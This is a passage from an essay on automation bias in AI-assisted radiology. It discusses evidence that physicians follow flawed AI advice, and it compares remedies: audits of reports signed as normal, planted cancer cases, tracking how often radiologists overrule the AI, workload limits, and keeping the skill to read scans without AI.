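Hospitals could teach radiologists that AI makes mistakes and that people tend to follow them. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

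Physicians who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is averaged over all six cases, so if it comes entirely from the three with flawed advice, the planted errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

As Sánchez points out, every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. But a 20-hour course alone was not enough protection. The participants worked from written cases, whereas a radiologist can check the AI's advice against the image.

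Telling people more about the software's accuracy may not help either. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* reports that doing so led to worse decisions when people without medical training looked for rare masses on mammograms.

Pesapane's team proposes teaching radiologists how AI commonly fails and reviewing cases where they and the AI disagreed. This seems more promising than a general course because a radiologist could learn, for example, that her hospital's tool overlooks tumours near the chest wall. But reviewing disagreements leaves out every cancer that she and the AI both missed.

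### Rereading signed reports

The main purpose of an audit is to detect when the radiologist's check has stopped working. An audit doesn't make a radiologist more careful on a given case, though knowing about it might. The obvious design is to have a second radiologist reread the images from a random sample of reports signed as normal, without seeing the AI's output or the first radiologist's conclusion.

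Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year, 600 of whom have cancer, and one radiologist reads each exam with AI. The AI marks 480 of the cancers and misses 120. The radiologists dismiss 5% of the correct marks (24 cancers) and catch 70% of the cancers the AI missed, which leaves another 36 undetected. That makes 60 missed cancers among about 96,000 exams signed off as normal, or one in 1,600.

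If the programme rereads 2% of the signed normals, it does 1,920 extra readings, which take about 32 hours at a minute each. These will include an average of 1.2 missed cancers a year. If the second radiologist finds 70% of them, which is optimistic given that both the AI and a colleague overlooked them, the audit finds 0.8 cancers a year.

If the catch rate halves to 35%, missed cancers rise from 60 to 102 a year, and the audit finds 1.4 a year instead of 0.8. Telling that increase from chance, using two standard deviations as before, would take nearly ten years, during which the programme would miss about 400 additional cancers. Rereading 10% would shorten the wait to about two years but take 160 hours of reading a year.

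Rereading the scans that were signed off as normal but that the AI scored as most suspicious would be more efficient. If the top 2% contained a quarter of the missed cancers, the audit would find about ten of them a year and would reveal a halved catch rate in about nine months. The programme could also recall the women whose cancers had been missed and treat them sooner.

Counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens, might reveal the problem sooner than a random 2% audit. The programme would have about 155 a year at the rate in MASAI's AI group. If half of the 42 additional missed cancers were diagnosed before the next screen, the increase would be noticeable after about a year and a half of screening, plus the time the cancers took to appear. Hospitals outside screening rarely have such a count.

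An editorial that Hall quotes recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local images. This is a good way to notice that a software update or new scanner has made the AI worse, and it takes little of the radiologists' time. But it measures only the AI's accuracy, so radiologists could start missing far more of the AI's errors without any change in the test results.

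### Planted cases

The most direct way to measure how often radiologists catch cancers that the AI has missed is to add such cases to their normal worklist and count how many they find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, showed that planting cases is feasible, although they were studying rare targets rather than AI. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the screening worklist of a US hospital. The 14 radiologists had consented to the study, but none reported recognising a planted case as they read it.

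In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. Much of the difference is probably because cancer was rarer in the clinic, where about 1% of cases had it, compared with half in the laboratory. The two settings also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that laboratory experiments with AI may make radiologists look more vigilant than they are at work.

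To measure the catch rate, a programme would have to plant cancers that its own AI leaves unmarked. With 12 such cases, it could treat five or fewer catches as a warning. A radiologist with a true catch rate of 70% would trigger the warning about 4% of the time, and one whose rate had halved to 35% would trigger it about 79% of the time. Planting 12 cases a year for each of the 20 radiologists in the example would take 240 readings, an eighth of the work of the 2% audit, and would give useful evidence about each radiologist within a year. A fall across the whole group would be obvious within weeks.

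Planted cases might improve the check. A radiologist who does 5,000 readings a year would normally see about six cancers that the AI had missed, and planted cases would triple that number. She would also learn at once whether she had caught each planted cancer.

Planting cases is very difficult in practice. Evans and colleagues had to invent names and records and stop the reports from becoming official, which was hard to do by hand. The hospital would have to rerun its AI on the planted images after each update, because the new version might mark some of them. For chest CTs, which have many possible findings, the hospital would need many more kinds of planted cases. Still, planting cases seems the best of the proposed audits, because it measures the catch rate directly.

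### Tracking how often radiologists overrule the AI

Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with the AI, but acknowledges that this needs testing. Monitoring takes almost no extra work once the software records both opinions, but the counts for each radiologist can be very small. In the lung-clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, an average radiologist read about 125 of these scans a year with AI. At the study's agreement rates, she would reject about two of the AI's flags a year and diagnose about three clots it hadn't flagged. A drop from three such diagnoses to one would be too small to show whether she had stopped searching for clots herself.

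Screening provides more data. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI recalled 1.2% of the women whose exams it had tagged as normal. If a radiologist read 3,000 such exams and recalled none of the women, that would suggest she had stopped looking, even though only one or two of them might have had a detectable cancer. A normal number of recalls would be weaker evidence that she was looking carefully, especially if she knew the hospital was counting them.

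### Limits on volume and speed

If busy shifts cause errors, a hospital could cap the number of cases each radiologist reads. Neuroradiology researchers have proposed 19 to 26 CT or MRI exams per shift. According to Health Imaging, researchers who studied 654 reports with errors want national guidelines on a safe number of scans. The radiologist Frank Lexa argued for mandatory limits in a 2021 opinion piece, according to Radiology Business' *5 reasons the time is not right for mandating limits*.

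Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2022), in *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology*, reviewed the research and concluded that there was too little evidence to write meaningful rules. They warned that arbitrary limits could do more harm than no limits. No study appears to have tested whether capping radiologists' workload or setting a minimum reading time reduces errors.

A workload limit also needs a unit of work. A cap of 26 scans, for example, would treat a simple head CT the same as a cancer patient's whole-body scan. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* reports that EU countries have no standard measure of radiologists' workload, and that hospitals often calculate it in ways that make them look busier. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology reporting figures for service planning 2022* (2022) says that managers who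 used reporting figures to judge individuals found it "unhelpful and often counterproductive".

Regulators do set such limits in cytology, the examination of cells under a microscope, where people who screen cervical smears also search many normal samples for a rare abnormality. The US federal rule reproduced by OMB.report allows each person at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Within that maximum, the laboratory must set a limit for each person based on a performance check that includes rereading 10% of certain cases the person called negative. It must reassess that limit at least every six months. New York's proposed revisions of August 2026 would set a stricter maximum of 80 gynaecological slides over at least eight hours, or six minutes a slide (Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026)).

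The cytology limits rose when software arrived. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the FDA set a maximum of 200 slides a day for people using the first image-assisted system, approved in 2003, and 170 for a later one. Reading 200 slides in eight hours leaves an average of 2.4 minutes per slide. Radiology would face the same pressure to raise any limit once AI made reading faster. The personal limit may be the more useful part of the cytology rule, which ties how much work a person may do to evidence of how well they do it.

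A minimum reading time for each scan would be easy to enforce, because software can record how long an image is open. But that record would not show whether the radiologist was searching the image or just waiting for the time to pass. The minimum would also use up much of the time that AI saves on easy cases.

### Keeping the skill to read without AI

All these remedies depend on the radiologist being able to find what the AI misses if she tries. The best-known evidence that this ability may fade is the 2025 colonoscopy study mentioned earlier. It covered 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some in the three months before AI came into routine use and the others in the three months after. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) fell by six percentage points, and after adjustment the odds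 of finding one were 31% lower.

The study was observational, and Sánchez notes that the season, the mix of patients or a longer-term trend could also explain the fall. Once some procedures used AI, the patients examined without it may have differed from earlier patients. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, which seems right.

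Even if the loss is real, patients may gain overall. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also cites, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If AI raises detection by 14 percentage points when doctors use it and lowers it by six when they don't, a clinic will detect adenomas in more patients overall as long as it uses AI in more than about 30% of procedures. The loss would matter more for sign-off, which relies on the radiologist's own ability to search for what the AI misses.

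There is no comparable study of radiologists. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a case study from a Swedish hospital, says that whether and how far radiologists lose skills still needs investigation. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, found no direct evidence that ultrasound staff lose skills. It raises more concern about trainees, who may never learn to work unaided if they use AI from the start.

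*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising their opinions of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which could teach them to look there next time. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. That makes a trainee more certain without teaching her anything about the image.

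Hospitals could protect radiologists' skill by having them read some cases with the AI switched off. If a radiologist did this for one case in 20, and AI normally cut her reading time by 15%, her output would fall by less than 1%. Trainees would need many more unaided cases, and the hospital would have to accept slower reporting while they learned.
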